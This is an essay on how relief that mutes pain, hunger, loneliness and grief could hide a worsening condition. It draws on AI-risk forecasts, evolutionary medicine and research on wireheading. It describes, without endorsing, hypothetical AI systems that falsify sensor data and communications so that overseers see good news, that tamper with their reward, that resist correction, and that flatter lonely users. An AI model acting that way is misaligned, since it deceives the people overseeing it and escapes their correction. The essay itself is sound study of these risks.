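# Muting pain, hunger and grief: when relief hides a worsening condition

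## Why people might fail to notice that their lives are getting worse

Pain, hunger, loneliness and grief normally accompany some harm or lack, such as an injury, an empty stomach, isolation or a death, and push people to do something about it. Medicine, and more recently software, can weaken these feelings without changing their causes. Painkillers do this, as do some uses of sedatives, appetite drugs and the chatbots that people turn to for company. Often the relief does no harm, and sometimes it improves health. It becomes a problem when the feeling was the only thing that would have sent someone to a doctor.

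In some forecasts of AI risk, life gets worse over years or decades, rather than through a machine seizing power overnight, while the official measures of success keep rising. Whether people would notice depends partly on whether the feelings that alert them to such a decline, such as pain, hunger and grief, stay intact.

### Getting what can be measured

The best-known forecast of this kind is *What failure looks like* (2019), a post by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Part I describes the slow decline. Part II concerns AI systems that seek influence for themselves, a scenario that may end in a sudden breakdown.

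Part I starts by distinguishing goals that are easy to measure from goals that are hard to measure. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work, because the result is quick and easy to observe. Someone who wants to help Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the society he hopes for has no such result to check, so trial and error doesn't work. They have to understand what they are doing and why it should turn out well. Christiano lists similar pairs. Reducing reported crime is easier to measure than preventing crime, and increasing wealth on paper is easier to measure than increasing real control over resources. Most relevant here, improving someone's reported life satisfaction is easier to measure than actually helping them live a good life.

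Reported satisfaction is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people want. Institutions have always tended to pursue proxies. Christiano argues that machine learning makes proxies diverge further from the real goals over time, because it can search a huge number of strategies for ones that raise the score. A police force under pressure to reduce complaints can hide its failures and intimidate the people who complain. Investors who want to change the world can end up with advisers who are skilled at making them believe they have.

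He goes further on legislation, saying that laws meant to appear to solve problems could eventually succeed by "undermining our ability to actually perceive problems", helped by ever more convincing stories about where the world is heading. He does not explain how this would happen. The post never discusses pain, hunger or grief, and nearly all its examples concern information, such as concealed records, flattering advice and a false sense of security. A drug or a chatbot that dulls a feeling would also weaken people's perception of problems, but that is an extension of his argument.

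He predicts that for a while people will recognise the failures, improve the measures and restrict the worst manipulation. Eventually that work will become too complicated for human reasoning and pass to systems that also pursue measurable goals. Much of the public will keep a vague sense that something has gone wrong, and populist movements will push for poorly targeted reform. Educated opinion will stay divided, partly because people really will be getting richer for a time.

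Christiano's later *Another (outer) alignment failure story* describes an extreme case of false reports. A fairly competent society audits its auditors, adds cameras to watch its cameras, and penalises any fraud it later discovers. The monitoring works for a long time, but it grows so complex that no human understands it. People are "healthier and happier in every way they can measure" until the end of the story, when machines seize the sensors and replace the data with images of good news.

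An early mishap in that story shows a weakness in this kind of plan. In a war game, defensive drones let the enemy take a city as long as the drones can corrupt its outgoing communications so that everything looks fine from outside. In a real war this might fool headquarters, but it would not fool anyone living in the city.

### Noticing and acting

Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, raise the question of whether people would notice their lives getting worse. They claim that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation in each, even if no AI system sets out to take power. They argue that institutions have served human interests because they needed humans to work, pay taxes and take part. Without that need, institutions lose much of their incentive to serve people.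 For example, a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits has little reason to ensure that its citizens are represented.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would not necessarily notice this and coordinate to stop it, because the pressures in one area spill into the others. Citizens might try to use politics to protect their place in the economy. But the companies that profit from replacing them would have the motive and the money to shape policy and public opinion, and each success would bring them more money to spend on influence.

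That is a serious answer to whether people would coordinate, but it deals much less with whether they would notice. Most of it could be true even if people saw exactly what was happening and could not stop it. Even the warning that AI may give states unprecedented influence over culture and behaviour appears there as a reason people would find it harder to coordinate.

Sam Clarke's *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (2020) similarly gives five reasons why society might not correct its course in Christiano's Part I: competition rewards whoever deploys AI systems first; the people who profit from them lobby against regulation; it is unclear for a while whether things are going badly; society comes to depend on the systems; and eventually the systems may resist correction. Only the third reason is about what people can perceive. In Clarke's example, a police chief may understand that a predictive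 algorithm is biased against people of colour and still keep it, because dropping it would probably raise the reported crime rate and damage the chief's career.

From here on, the "detection objection" is only that people would notice a fall in their real welfare even if every official measure looked good. A critic of the slow-failure story can raise this objection and still accept that people might be powerless to stop the decline or might blame the wrong cause.

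The closest published argument to this objection is in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) by the Czech philosopher Petr Jedlička. He objects that the slow-failure scenarios include feedback effects that make matters worse but none that counteract them. He finds it implausible that societies would fail to reflect on their own condition, citing the Luddites of 1811–12, the farm labourers who broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and recent labour action in creative industries over the use of AI. In a footnote, he remarks that Kulveit and colleagues seem to expect AI systems to leave people "neutralised or placated".

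Jedlička is writing about collective reaction, though, not about felt pain or hunger. One of his premises also makes the outcome less certain than his examples suggest. Following a long tradition in sociology, he holds that people respond to their situation as they interpret it, whatever the objective facts, so a placated population might find its situation acceptable.

### The detection objection at its strongest

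The objection is stronger if it starts from pain, hunger and grief, which people feel directly. Official statistics reach people through clerks, instruments and software, and someone can falsify them at any stage. A ministry can publish twice the true harvest figure, but a family with nothing to eat will still know that it is hungry. Nor can anyone persuade a man with a broken wrist that he is uninjured, or a widow that her husband is alive.

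These feelings can be trusted as a safeguard for other reasons too. They arise separately in billions of people, so there is no central record to corrupt. They are also hard to ignore, and because they are unpleasant, people want to know the cause and will ask their neighbours whether they feel the same. If real welfare fell a long way, a great many people would therefore know it, even if the dashboards did not show it.

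This is harder to dismiss given the outcome Kulveit and colleagues fear. They think disempowerment could plausibly lead to human extinction, partly because human flourishing takes substantial resources. People losing resources on that scale would presumably be losing food, heating and medical care, and those losses would hurt well before they killed anyone.

The objection is limited to harms that come with a feeling. Losing political influence causes no pain in itself. A commenter on Richard Ngo's post *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI* argues that human reasoning could lose relative influence over the future while people benefit enormously. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) describes hypothetical "happy slaves" who let an AI choose their dinner, their partner and their vote because deciding is tiring. Such people could be badly off without feeling any distress.

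Some evidence from ordinary use of AI points the same way. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large-scale analysis of conversations with AI assistants, describes users who treat the assistant as an authority and appear to follow its scripts for personal decisions word for word. The study defines disempowerment partly by how inaccurate a person's beliefs about reality are. People can hold inaccurate beliefs comfortably, so a high rate of such cases would be little evidence about whether people can still tell when they are hungry or in pain.

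Some critics doubt that the slow decline would get that far. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) stresses that people have self-interested reasons not to lose control completely. Its author guesses that, in a world that has solved the technical problem of alignment, the disempowerment of all humans is about ten times less likely than a catastrophe from misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power. This guess relies partly on self-interest to limit the decline, but self-interest can do that only if people can tell that their interests are suffering, which is disputed.

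### A false report, a painkiller and a filling

A toothache shows which part of the detection objection is right and which part is open to challenge. Suppose decay is spreading through a man's back tooth, and the tooth hurts.

In one version, his clinic falsely reports that the X-ray is clear and the tooth is healthy. But the tooth keeps throbbing, and after a bad night he stops believing the clinic and finds another dentist. The detection objection works well for this case and for most of Christiano's examples, at least where people can feel the harm.

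In another version he keeps taking a strong painkiller and sleeps well while the decay moves towards the root. Nobody has lied to him, and if a survey asked how his tooth felt, he could truthfully say it felt fine.

Or a dentist removes the decay and puts in a filling. The pain goes and he sleeps well, this time because the cause of the pain is gone.

Only the painkiller is a case of muting, which means weakening an unpleasant feeling (the distress signal) without improving the underlying condition, here the decay. A filling treats the decay itself, while a false report leaves the feeling unchanged but gives wrong information about it. Real remedies do not always fit these categories neatly, since a single drug may relieve a symptom and also help with its cause.

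Muting is awkward for the objection because a man who takes painkillers for a toothache and a man who has the tooth filled would describe the next morning in the same words. Neither their feelings nor any score based on their reports would distinguish the two cases. An adviser who aimed only to raise reported comfort would have no reason to recommend the filling over the cheaper painkiller. AI systems trained on user feedback may face a similar incentive.

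If the man takes painkillers from Monday until his dentist can see him on Thursday, they spare him three days of pain without delaying his treatment. Muting is harmful when it masks a condition, meaning that it causes someone to miss the condition or find it later than they otherwise would. The painkillers would mask the decay if he felt so much better by Wednesday that he cancelled the appointment. Even then, a routine X-ray a few months later might find it. The X-ray would be a substitute monitor, another way of detecting the condition once the feeling has gone. Blood tests and mortality counts can also be substitute monitors, as can a relative who notices that he has stopped chewing on one side.

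Three conditions must hold for muting to defeat the objection that people would notice their lives getting worse. First, the feeling has to fade enough, and for long enough, that people stop acting on it. If a pill wears off overnight, the warning comes back. Second, the underlying condition must persist or get worse. If it heals by itself, or if nothing was wrong, the relief is simply a gain. This is why the psychologist Paul Bloom's argument about loneliness depends on what the feeling normally prompts people to do. Third, there must be no other way to catch the condition in time.

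A painkiller could easily keep someone from noticing that a tooth is getting worse. This is much less likely to happen to a whole society, because the relief would have to reach a large share of the people whose lives were getting worse. It would also have to mute more than one feeling, since a drug that suppresses appetite does nothing for grief. Wireheading, in which a person or machine obtains the reward signal directly whatever the state of the world, would mute all these feelings at once, whereas ordinary remedies would have to mute them separately.

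Muting can hide a decline without anyone lying, because people seek relief of their own accord, and they are usually right to. When reports are false, people can still notice a decline by how they feel. Muting dulls those feelings, which leaves people dependent on accurate reports. A decline therefore goes undetected only if both safeguards fail over the same period. In a famine, for example, either hunger or accurate mortality figures would reveal what was happening.

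Several of the obstacles on Clarke's list, especially dependence on the systems, are likely to grow with time. If people notice a decline some years late, they could therefore be unable to reverse it, even if they would have done so earlier.

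## What pain, hunger and loneliness are for, and when muting them does harm

A drug that makes someone feel hot may lead them to take off their sweater in a cool room. The evolutionary psychiatrist Randolph Nesse uses this example in *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses* to show that people act to correct what they perceive. They correct the real condition only to the extent that their perceptions are accurate.

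Muting a feeling therefore deprives someone of a useful warning only if the feeling reflected a real condition and would have led them to do something that helped. Pain, hunger, loneliness and grief meet these requirements to very different degrees.

### What each feeling tracks

The International Association for the Study of Pain defines pain as "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" that accompanies actual or potential tissue damage, or resembles an experience that does. The sensory part is where it hurts, how strongly, and whether it burns or stabs. The emotional part is the unpleasantness, which makes a person want the pain to stop. When someone has a toothache, the unpleasantness motivates them to see a dentist, and the sensory part lets them show the dentist which tooth hurts.

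Pain makes people pull away from whatever is injuring them and avoid it next time. It also keeps them from moving an injured limb while it heals, and it can alert others that they need help. Nesse and Schulkin (2019) point out in *An evolutionary medicine perspective on pain and its disorders* that even the small shifts of posture people make in a chair protect their skin and joints from pressure and poor blood supply. People born unable to feel pain accumulate damage to their skin and joints.

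Hunger prompts people to eat and roughly tracks their energy balance, which is the energy they take in and store compared with the energy they use. Habit or the smell of bread can make a well-fed person hungry, and Nesse cites the obesity epidemic as a case where the body's mechanisms for limiting weight fail in modern surroundings. An hour of hunger is seldom a sign of trouble in a person with ample fat stores, but a frail patient who never feels hungry may be in danger.

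The neuroscientist John Cacioppo compared loneliness with hunger and physical pain. He argued that loneliness pushes people to look for company and repair their relationships, much as hunger pushes them to look for food. It depends on the gap between the relationships people have and the ones they want, so two people who see others equally rarely can differ greatly in how lonely they feel. Loneliness is also harder to relieve than hunger is for someone with food at home, because it requires another person's cooperation.

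### Whether grief has a function

Grief is harder to explain because it comes after the loss, when nothing can bring the dead person back. In *An Evolutionary Framework for Understanding Grief*, Nesse (2005) disagrees with the psychologist John Archer, who regards grief as a by-product of attachment. Strong bonds keep people together through ordinary absences, but Archer argues that natural selection could not produce them without also producing useless suffering when an absence is permanent. He thinks grief harms people's health and ability to carry on too much for selection to have favoured it in its own right.

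Nesse replies that something can do great harm and still be useful. Diarrhoea kills many children, yet the capacity for it persists because it clears infections from the gut. He thinks grief is probably a specialised form of sadness. A mother whose child has just drowned will search, call for help, get her other children out of the water and warn others, and later keep her children away from that danger. The prospect of grief also gives people a reason to protect one another before anyone dies.

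In support, Nesse cites studies in which people's estimated grief rises with how closely they were related to the dead person and is greatest for children on the verge of adulthood. Attachment alone would not obviously predict this peak, since parents and teenagers often get on badly. But he concedes that close relatives also tend to be emotionally close, which makes the two explanations hard to separate.

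In *Grief Functions as an Honest Indicator of Commitment*, Winegard, Reynolds and colleagues (2014) propose that grief has a social function. Long grief is a burden and hard to fake, so other people can treat it as evidence that the mourner forms real bonds. Nesse mentions a man who showed so little grief that a court convicted him of murdering his wife, mainly on that evidence. *Good Grief*, a commentary on the proposal, explains that a burdensome signal is informative only if the size of the burden depends on the quality being signalled. A peacock's large tail, for example, is somewhat less of a burden to a healthier bird. It is not obvious that grief works this way, because the people who were most attached seem to suffer the most.

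Nesse hoped to test whether grief is useful by finding people who did not grieve and seeing what went wrong in their lives. He used a large study that had interviewed older couples before one partner died. Six months after the death, 17% of the surviving spouses said they had never felt intense pain or grief over it. The people who reported little grief seemed to adapt well. In *New Book on Evolutionary Psychiatry*, he says the project did not answer his question.

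That result is weak evidence against grief being essential. Six widows said they had never felt grief, loneliness or longing after their husbands died, but three of them also reported painful waves of missing their husbands within the past month. The participants were also older people who had lost a spouse, whereas most of the benefits Nesse proposes come from protecting children and other relatives.

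Easing grief cannot make the death any worse, but it might make people less likely to help the living, for example by warning the neighbours about the water. If Archer is right, even that harm would be small.

### The smoke detector principle

Most headaches and coughs are not signs of anything dangerous. *The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) explains such frequent false alarms by comparing the body's defences to smoke detectors. A detector that goes off whenever toast burns is a nuisance, but a less sensitive one might miss a fire.

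Nesse expresses this as a rule for acting under uncertainty. It pays to respond whenever the probability of harm, p, is greater than the cost of responding, C, divided by the harm that the response would avoid, H:

p > C / H

In his example, running from a noise burns 100 calories, and a lion attack would do as much harm as losing 10,000. The animal should run whenever the chance of a lion is above 1%. If it ran from a hundred noises that each had about a 1% chance of being a lion, roughly 99 of its escapes would be unnecessary, even though it was following the best available rule.

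This version assumes that running always saves the animal. If a response only reduces the damage, H is the size of the reduction, as Nesse (2004) states explicitly in *What's Your Law?*

The share of false alarms depends on how common danger is and how easily its cues can be told from harmless ones. In *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses*, Nesse models a danger that does 1,000 times as much harm as the defensive response. The typical dangerous cue is two standard deviations stronger than the typical harmless one. If the two kinds of cue are equally common, half of all responses are false alarms. If only one cue in ten is dangerous, 89% of responses are. Nesse had found no measurements of how well real bodily defences separate the two, so these numbers illustrate the reasoning and are not estimates of how much pain is unnecessary.

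### A worked example

Suppose 100 people have the same stomach pain and two of them have a serious illness. Visiting a clinic costs each person 200 in money and lost time, and prevents harm worth 20,000 for someone who is ill. A visit is worthwhile if the chance of illness is above 200 divided by 20,000, or 1%. The chance here is 2%, so all 100 should go, at a total cost of 20,000.

If they all take a painkiller and stay at home, they save the cost of the visits, but two of them suffer harm of 20,000 each. The total cost is then 40,000, twice as much as if they had all made the visit.

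Yet 98 of the 100 people who took the painkiller were right that nothing serious was wrong, so almost none of them would learn from experience that the policy was a bad one. Nesse similarly warns doctors that blocking a defence with a drug may be unsafe for the next patient even if it was safe for many earlier ones.

A substitute monitor, such as a blood test, could take the place of pain. If the test finds 80% of real cases and raises no false alarms, it finds 1.6 of the two cases on average, leading to visits that cost 320. The missed 0.4 of a case costs 8,000. The total of 8,320 is well under half the cost of sending everyone to the clinic, and nobody has to put up with the pain. This assumes that the test is free and finds the illness early enough for the visit to work just as well.

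The same test does much worse if ten of the 100 people are ill:

| What the 100 people do | Total cost if 2 are ill | Total cost if 10 are ill |
|---|---:|---:|
| Everyone visits the clinic | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Everyone mutes the pain, with no test | 40,000 | 200,000 |
| Everyone mutes the pain, with a test that finds 80% of cases | 8,320 | 41,600 |

With two people ill, the test has to find just over half of the cases to make muting cheaper than universal visits, but with ten ill, it has to find about 91%. During a slow decline, a monitor that is good enough while few people are in trouble can therefore become inadequate as more people get into trouble, even if it still catches the same share of cases.

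### The conditions for harm

The general formula is short. If a monitor catches a share s of real cases, the average cost of muting an alarm is

p × [sC + (1 − s)H]

plus whatever the monitor costs. Muting does more harm than good when this total exceeds C, the cost of simply responding. Without a monitor, s is zero and the condition becomes p > C / H again.

Muting pain, hunger or loneliness does harm when the feeling signals a real problem often enough, when responding would prevent a lot of damage, and when the available ways of monitoring the problem miss too many cases or find them too late. As with the toothache, the muting also has to keep people from getting help.

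Painkillers are often a good idea, partly because modern medicine has changed the risks of muting pain. A scan supplies information that the body lacks, and an antibiotic makes it less dangerous to catch an infection late. Without such help, muting every alarm from a perfectly tuned body should do more harm than good on average, because that body would raise an alarm only when the probability of a threat was high enough to justify one.

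The other part is that natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, however unpleasant it is for the person. Suppose each of the 100 people values avoiding the stomach pain at 300. With that included, leaving the pain unmuted and visiting the clinic costs each of them 500, or 50,000 in total. Muting every alarm costs 40,000, so it is the better policy even without a test. Nesse wrote in 2004 that blocking defences yields a net benefit only if people can anticipate when the normal response is essential. That condition is too strict once relief from suffering counts as a benefit in itself.

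Suppressing a patient's cough too strongly after surgery can lead to pneumonia, and doctors should not give antidiarrhoeal drugs for infections with *Shigella* bacteria. But blocking a fever only slightly prolongs chickenpox. When Nesse reviewed the subject, nobody had studied whether blocking a fever also prolongs influenza.

These examples give less reason to worry about painkillers, because pain protects people differently from coughing. A cough itself clears the lungs, so a drug that suppresses it removes the protection along with the discomfort. Pain protects people largely by changing their behaviour. Someone who knows that her ankle is broken can mute the pain fairly safely, because she can still decide to rest it. Someone who takes a painkiller before finding out what is wrong is at greater risk.

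### Bloom's argument about AI and loneliness

Paul Bloom's July 2025 *New Yorker* essay, "A.I. Is About to Solve Loneliness. That's a Problem", likens loneliness to a toothache of the soul, according to *In the News*, a report for his department at the University of Toronto (Pereira, 2025).

Bloom argues that the discomfort of loneliness can push people to text a friend, turn up for brunch or open a dating app. It can also make them treat the people already in their lives better, by controlling their moods, handling conflict and taking a real interest in others. An AI companion might remove the discomfort without supplying any of those relationships. People would then make less effort, and Bloom suspects that "we may not like what we become without it".

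Bloom has a second worry, which he explains in a Nautilus interview, *What's Wrong with Having an AI Friend?* (2025). Friends disagree with people, get bored by their stories and have things of their own to say, and this friction helps people improve. Chatbots that flatter their users offer none of it, and Bloom is most concerned about the young. A chatbot that argued back would provide some friction, but it might not solve the first problem, because users who enjoyed the arguments might still stay at home.

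Whether an AI companion mutes loneliness or partly cures it depends on what the lonely person lacks. It gives people who lack conversation something close to the real thing, more like a meal than an appetite suppressant. For people who lack someone who cares about them, it supplies only the appearance of care if, as Bloom thinks, chatbots are not conscious.

Pereira notes that Bloom's essay cites a 2023 report by the US Surgeon General linking loneliness to heart disease, stroke, dementia and early death. This evidence does not show whether the feeling itself damages health. If it does, for example through stress, muting it should help. If the damage comes from having nobody to notice that you are ill, a chatbot that only cheers you up would leave the danger in place.

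Bloom makes an exception for people like an 80-year-old woman with dementia whose family never visits and whom others find hard to talk to. He suggests that nothing could be better for her than a chatbot, which would listen for hours however often she repeated herself.

The smoke detector formula explains this exception. Her loneliness is accurate, since she really is isolated, but she can do very little about it. The harm she could avoid by responding, H, is close to zero, so no probability is high enough to justify leaving her lonely to preserve the warning.

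The exception holds only if nobody else would act on her loneliness either. Nesse and Schulkin note that pain can communicate a need for help, and visible loneliness presumably can too. A care worker who finds her crying may sit with her or ring her son. If the chatbot keeps her cheerful, he may never get that call. In Bloom's example the family has already stopped visiting, so she may lose little if the chatbot hides her loneliness. The case for the chatbot is weaker for a resident whose relatives would come if they knew she was unhappy.

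Bloom does not think a few bad outcomes would settle the matter. He compares chatbots with self-driving cars, which should be judged by whether they kill people less often than human drivers do. Companion chatbots should likewise be judged by whether people become depressed, delusional or suicidal more often after talking to one than after talking to a therapist, their mother or a friend. That comparison would detect acute harm but not the friendships people never make, which are Bloom's main worry.

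### The test of chronic pain

Chronic pain is a good test of Bloom's argument because pain is a useful kind of discomfort that often stops being useful when it becomes chronic. About 10% of people in the United States report severe chronic back pain, according to Nesse and Schulkin. Patient Care Online's *A New Definition for "Pain"* explains that the intensity of chronic pain often has no clear correlation with the amount of tissue damage, or with whether there is any.

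Nesse and Schulkin suggest one way pain could outlast an injury. After repeated injuries the nervous system becomes more sensitive, so that milder stimuli hurt. This makes sense in a dangerous environment, where repeated damage suggests a person needs more protection. But a lower pain threshold produces more pain, which can lower the threshold further, and this cycle may continue after the injury has healed.

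For a patient in that state, p is close to zero. Her pain is no longer evidence of damage, so muting it loses very little information. The painkiller could still hide a new, unrelated illness, but it would make no sense to advise her to leave her back pain untreated just because pain is generally useful.

Some loneliness may be like this. A woman might move back to her home town and see her friends every week, yet still feel that nobody wants her. Bloom's exception does not cover her, because she is able to act and already has. She now has company, so the feeling no longer serves a purpose, and easing it might be the right treatment.

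Bloom distinguishes the loneliness of a child at summer camp, or of a newcomer to a city, from long-term loneliness "that just destroys the soul". His argument is strongest for the newcomer, whose discomfort may well get him out of the flat within a week. It is much weaker for someone who has been lonely for ten years, because another month of discomfort probably won't lead her to friends if a decade of it hasn't.

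Loneliness is only partly comparable to chronic pain, though. Back pain can persist long after the injury has healed, but a man who has been lonely for ten years may have had nobody to talk to in all that time. In that case his loneliness still reflects his situation accurately, but he has been unable to do anything about it. He may need practical help, such as a lift to a weekly lunch club, more than he needs the feeling to go away.

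Relief can also change how sensitive a person is later. Nesse suggests that drugs which prevent panic attacks may help reset the threshold for panic, since each attack makes the next more likely. But Nesse and Schulkin cite an experiment in which repeated doses of opioids prolonged rats' pain after surgery. A companion chatbot could plausibly help or harm in the long run. One that gave a shy man enough practice and confidence to ring an old friend would make him less lonely. One that filled all his evenings could leave him more awkward with people.

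## Wireheading, adaptive preferences and contentment without welfare

Wireheading, the direct supply of reward, is named after experiments on rats with wires in their brains. Those experiments only partly support the often-repeated story that the rats were so blissful they starved.

### Rats at the pedal

According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1999), the psychologist James Olds noticed that a rat exploring an open enclosure kept returning to the place where he had last given it a brief electric shock through an electrode in its brain. Olds and Milner (1954) reported in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* that such shocks could act as a reward.

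*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) describes rats that could send an electric current into their own brains by stepping on a pedal. When the pedal delivered no current, they stepped on it about 25 times in the first hour, because it lay in front of the only opening in the box, and at most five times an hour after that. With an electrode in a rewarding place, they pressed at least 200 times an hour, and up to 7,000 at the best sites. Olds and his colleagues placed 76 electrodes across the middle and front of the brain. Rats sought more stimulation at 36 of these points, avoided the pedal at 11, and did neither at the other 29.

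To compare this reward with food, the experimenters put an electrified grid between two levers. A rat got three stimulations at one lever, then had to cross the grid to get three more at the other. The experimenters increased the shock to its feet until it stopped crossing. Well-fed rats endured far more painful shocks for brain stimulation than rats that hadn't eaten for 24 hours endured for food. Olds judged the drive for stimulation to be, in some cases, at least twice as strong as a day's hunger.

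One rat pressed the pedal more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. But the result depended heavily on where the electrode was. A rat with an electrode further forward in the brain pressed 1,000 times in a daily one-hour session, but only 1,000 times in total when it had the pedal for a whole day, apparently because it had had enough.

Routtenberg and Lindy (1965), in *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, studied how the availability of stimulation affected bar-pressing for food in rats that were short of food. The starvation story comes from experiments that offered rats a choice between food and stimulation. *Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation* recounts that rats with electrodes in the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of fibres that runs through the hypothalamus,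 chose stimulation over food even when this led to starvation.

That paper's own experiment had a different result. Its rats received continuous stimulation of the same tract for up to six weeks. They lost weight at first, but their weight stabilised within one to three weeks and then rose while the current was still on. The paper claims that this "unambiguously" refutes the idea that stimulation overrides the need to eat. That goes too far, because these rats did not have to press anything and could eat without losing any stimulation. The two results could both be explained if stimulation competes with food for the animal's time without removing its hunger. A starving rat at a pedal may still be hungry, in which case the current has not muted the signal.

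Rats do not always prefer brain stimulation to other rewards. In *Brain Stimulation Reward Supports More Consistent and Accurate Rodent Decision-Making*, McMurray, Conway and Roitman (2017) let rats choose between stimulation and sugar pellets. The rats either clearly preferred the sugar or had no preference.

### Wanting and liking

Even the rats that never left the pedal may not have felt pleasure. *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain* (Norgren, 2015) credits the 1954 paper with having "brought pleasure into the brain", and researchers long treated reward and pleasure as much the same thing. By the 1980s they knew that dopamine, a chemical messenger, was central to reward, and the dominant theory was that it produced the pleasure.

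*The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* explains why the theory that dopamine is pleasure fitted addiction poorly. Repeated drug use can make the dopamine system more sensitive. If dopamine were pleasure, long-term users should enjoy each dose more and need less of the drug, but addiction is not thought to work that way.

Researchers now separate liking, the pleasure of having something, from wanting, the pull to get it. In rats, they measure liking by how the animal's face and mouth react to a taste. Raising dopamine makes rats run more eagerly towards sweet food, work harder for it and eat more of it, but *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* reports that it does not reliably change their liking reactions. The same seems to hold for people. The drug L-DOPA produces surges of dopamine, yet ordinary people who take it do not rate their pleasure higher, according to *Evolving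 Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*. When a drug such as amphetamine raises dopamine, the surge predicts how much people want more of the drug much better than it predicts how much they like it.

Pedal-pressing measures wanting. A rat that presses thousands of times an hour could be contented, or it could be getting little pleasure and be unable to stop. The difference matters for the detection objection because a contented person has no complaint to make, while someone who keeps using a thing she no longer enjoys can tell others that she wishes she could give it up. A later trial with chatbots measured wanting and liking separately in their users.

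### The delusion box

Computer scientists have studied wireheading in artificial agents, where brain chemistry doesn't complicate the question. Ring and Orseau's 2011 paper *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* considered which kinds of ideal agent would falsify their own inputs if they could. Its agents were based on AIXI, a mathematical ideal that weighs every computable environment consistent with its experience and picks the action with the best expected result. Such an agent cannot be built because this calculation is not computable.

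In Ring and Orseau's model, each observation from the world passes through a delusion box before it reaches the agent. The box runs a program that can turn any observation into any other, though the initial program leaves observations unchanged. At every step the agent chooses an action in the world and a program for the box. Ring and Orseau consider four agents that differ in what they maximise.

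A reinforcement-learning agent maximises a reward between 0 and 1 that arrives as part of each observation. It can program the box to make every reward 1. Suppose it believes with probability p that the box exists, and that it would earn an average reward of r by honest means. Using the box is worth at least p per step. Not using it is worth at most pr + (1 − p), and that generously assumes full reward in any world without a box. So the agent will use the box by the time

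p > 1 / (2 − r)

An agent that gets a reward of 0.5 honestly switches by the time it is about 67% sure of the box, while one that gets 0.9 may wait until it is about 91% sure. A higher honest reward delays the switch, but prevents it only if the world already gives the maximum reward.

A goal-seeking agent scores once, when its observations satisfy some goal, and the score halves with every step of delay. If three faked observations would satisfy the goal and reaching it without the box takes ten steps, the agent will use the box even if the chance of success is just above 1 in 128. A prediction-seeking agent scores by correctly predicting its next observation. Because the world is hard to predict, this agent programs the box to show it something predictable.

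A knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can. It already knows whatever it tells the box to display, so relying on the box would leave the agent ignorant of the world behind the display. Ring and Orseau argue that the optimal agent of this kind will not use the box consistently.

Ring and Orseau compare the reinforcement-learning agent to a drug user, with the large difference that the agent has to falsify only its reward. It can let all its other information through, so it can still see and reason about the world. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace what they see with fakes, and Ring and Orseau think this blindness makes them more like human drug users.

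The difference becomes important once the agents can die, as they can in the second half of the paper, where the environment can overwrite their code. Ring and Orseau argue that, in a simplified case, an optimal reinforcement-learning agent that already receives the maximum reward acts exactly like an agent whose sole aim is to survive. It would stop pressing the pedal to eat, because it gets no reward once it is dead. A man who takes painkillers for his tooth but has it X-rayed every month is in a similar position, since he is comfortable but still knows the state of his tooth. The prediction-seeking agent faces a worse choice, because it needs information about the world to survive, but any new information may make its predictions less accurate.

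Ring and Orseau present most of these results as "arguments" and give proofs only where they can. Bill Hibbard, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), points out that even the formally written arguments are not complete proofs. He also finds the knowledge-seeking agent too specialised to be much use for other jobs.

### Two ways to tamper with a reward

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, divide the problem in two. An agent can change the rule that turns information into reward, or it can change the information the rule receives. They count pleasure-giving drugs as a human example of the first and virtual reality as a human example of the second. (Their aside that Olds and Milner's rats forgot to eat and sleep is looser than Olds's own data, in which the rat slept after 26 hours.)

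The method is to draw the agent's situation as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. An agent has an incentive to tamper only if it can change the reward process in a way that would raise its later reward. There is no such incentive if no path of arrows leads from its action through the reward process to a reward. Even if a path exists, there may be no incentive, because an agent that already got the maximum reward in every situation would gain nothing by tampering.

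In the running example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a small grid. Its designers want diamonds in the goal area. In one version, the reward rule mistakenly favours rocks. The agent can correct the rule by visiting the user's square, and can also change it by stepping on two other squares. The best policy for an ordinary reward-maximiser is to make the rule reward both rocks and diamonds, then collect everything. In another version, the agent can add fake diamonds to its own view, like pictures taped to a camera lens. It covers the view with them and walks to the goal area.

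Drugs can mute pain in either of these ways. A local anaesthetic stops the signal before it reaches the brain, much as the pictures block the camera. A drug that leaves the pain but makes it bother the patient less is closer to changing the rule.

Everitt and colleagues also describe ways to design agents that have no reason to tamper, and two of these have close human counterparts. In one, the agent judges possible futures by its current reward rule. Similarly, a mother offered a pill that would stop her minding whether her children were ill would refuse it, because she judges life after the pill by what she cares about today. But some agents built this way also resist correction. In the grid, an agent that plans for changes to its own reward rule will avoid the user and so keep its mistaken preference for rocks.

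The other design, which Hibbard proposed, bases the reward on what the agent believes about the world given everything it has observed. Pictures on the lens earn the agent no reward, because it still knows where the real diamonds are. Likewise, someone who cares about his teeth, and not only about toothache, has a reason to keep his dental appointment after the painkiller has worked. But Everitt and colleagues note that an agent's beliefs can track the task only if some of its observations reveal how the task is going. A person who has muted the pain has to get those observations from a substitute monitor.

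### The experience machine

The mother who refuses the pill cares about something other than how she will feel. In 1974, Robert Nozick tried to show that most people do. He imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you liked for the rest of your life, and you would believe they were real. He thought most people would decline to use it, which suggested that they valued actually doing things and living in contact with reality. *The Experience Machine*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that he was arguing against mental statism, the family of views on which only mental states determine how well a life goes. The best known of these views is hedonism, which holds that only pleasure is good in itself.

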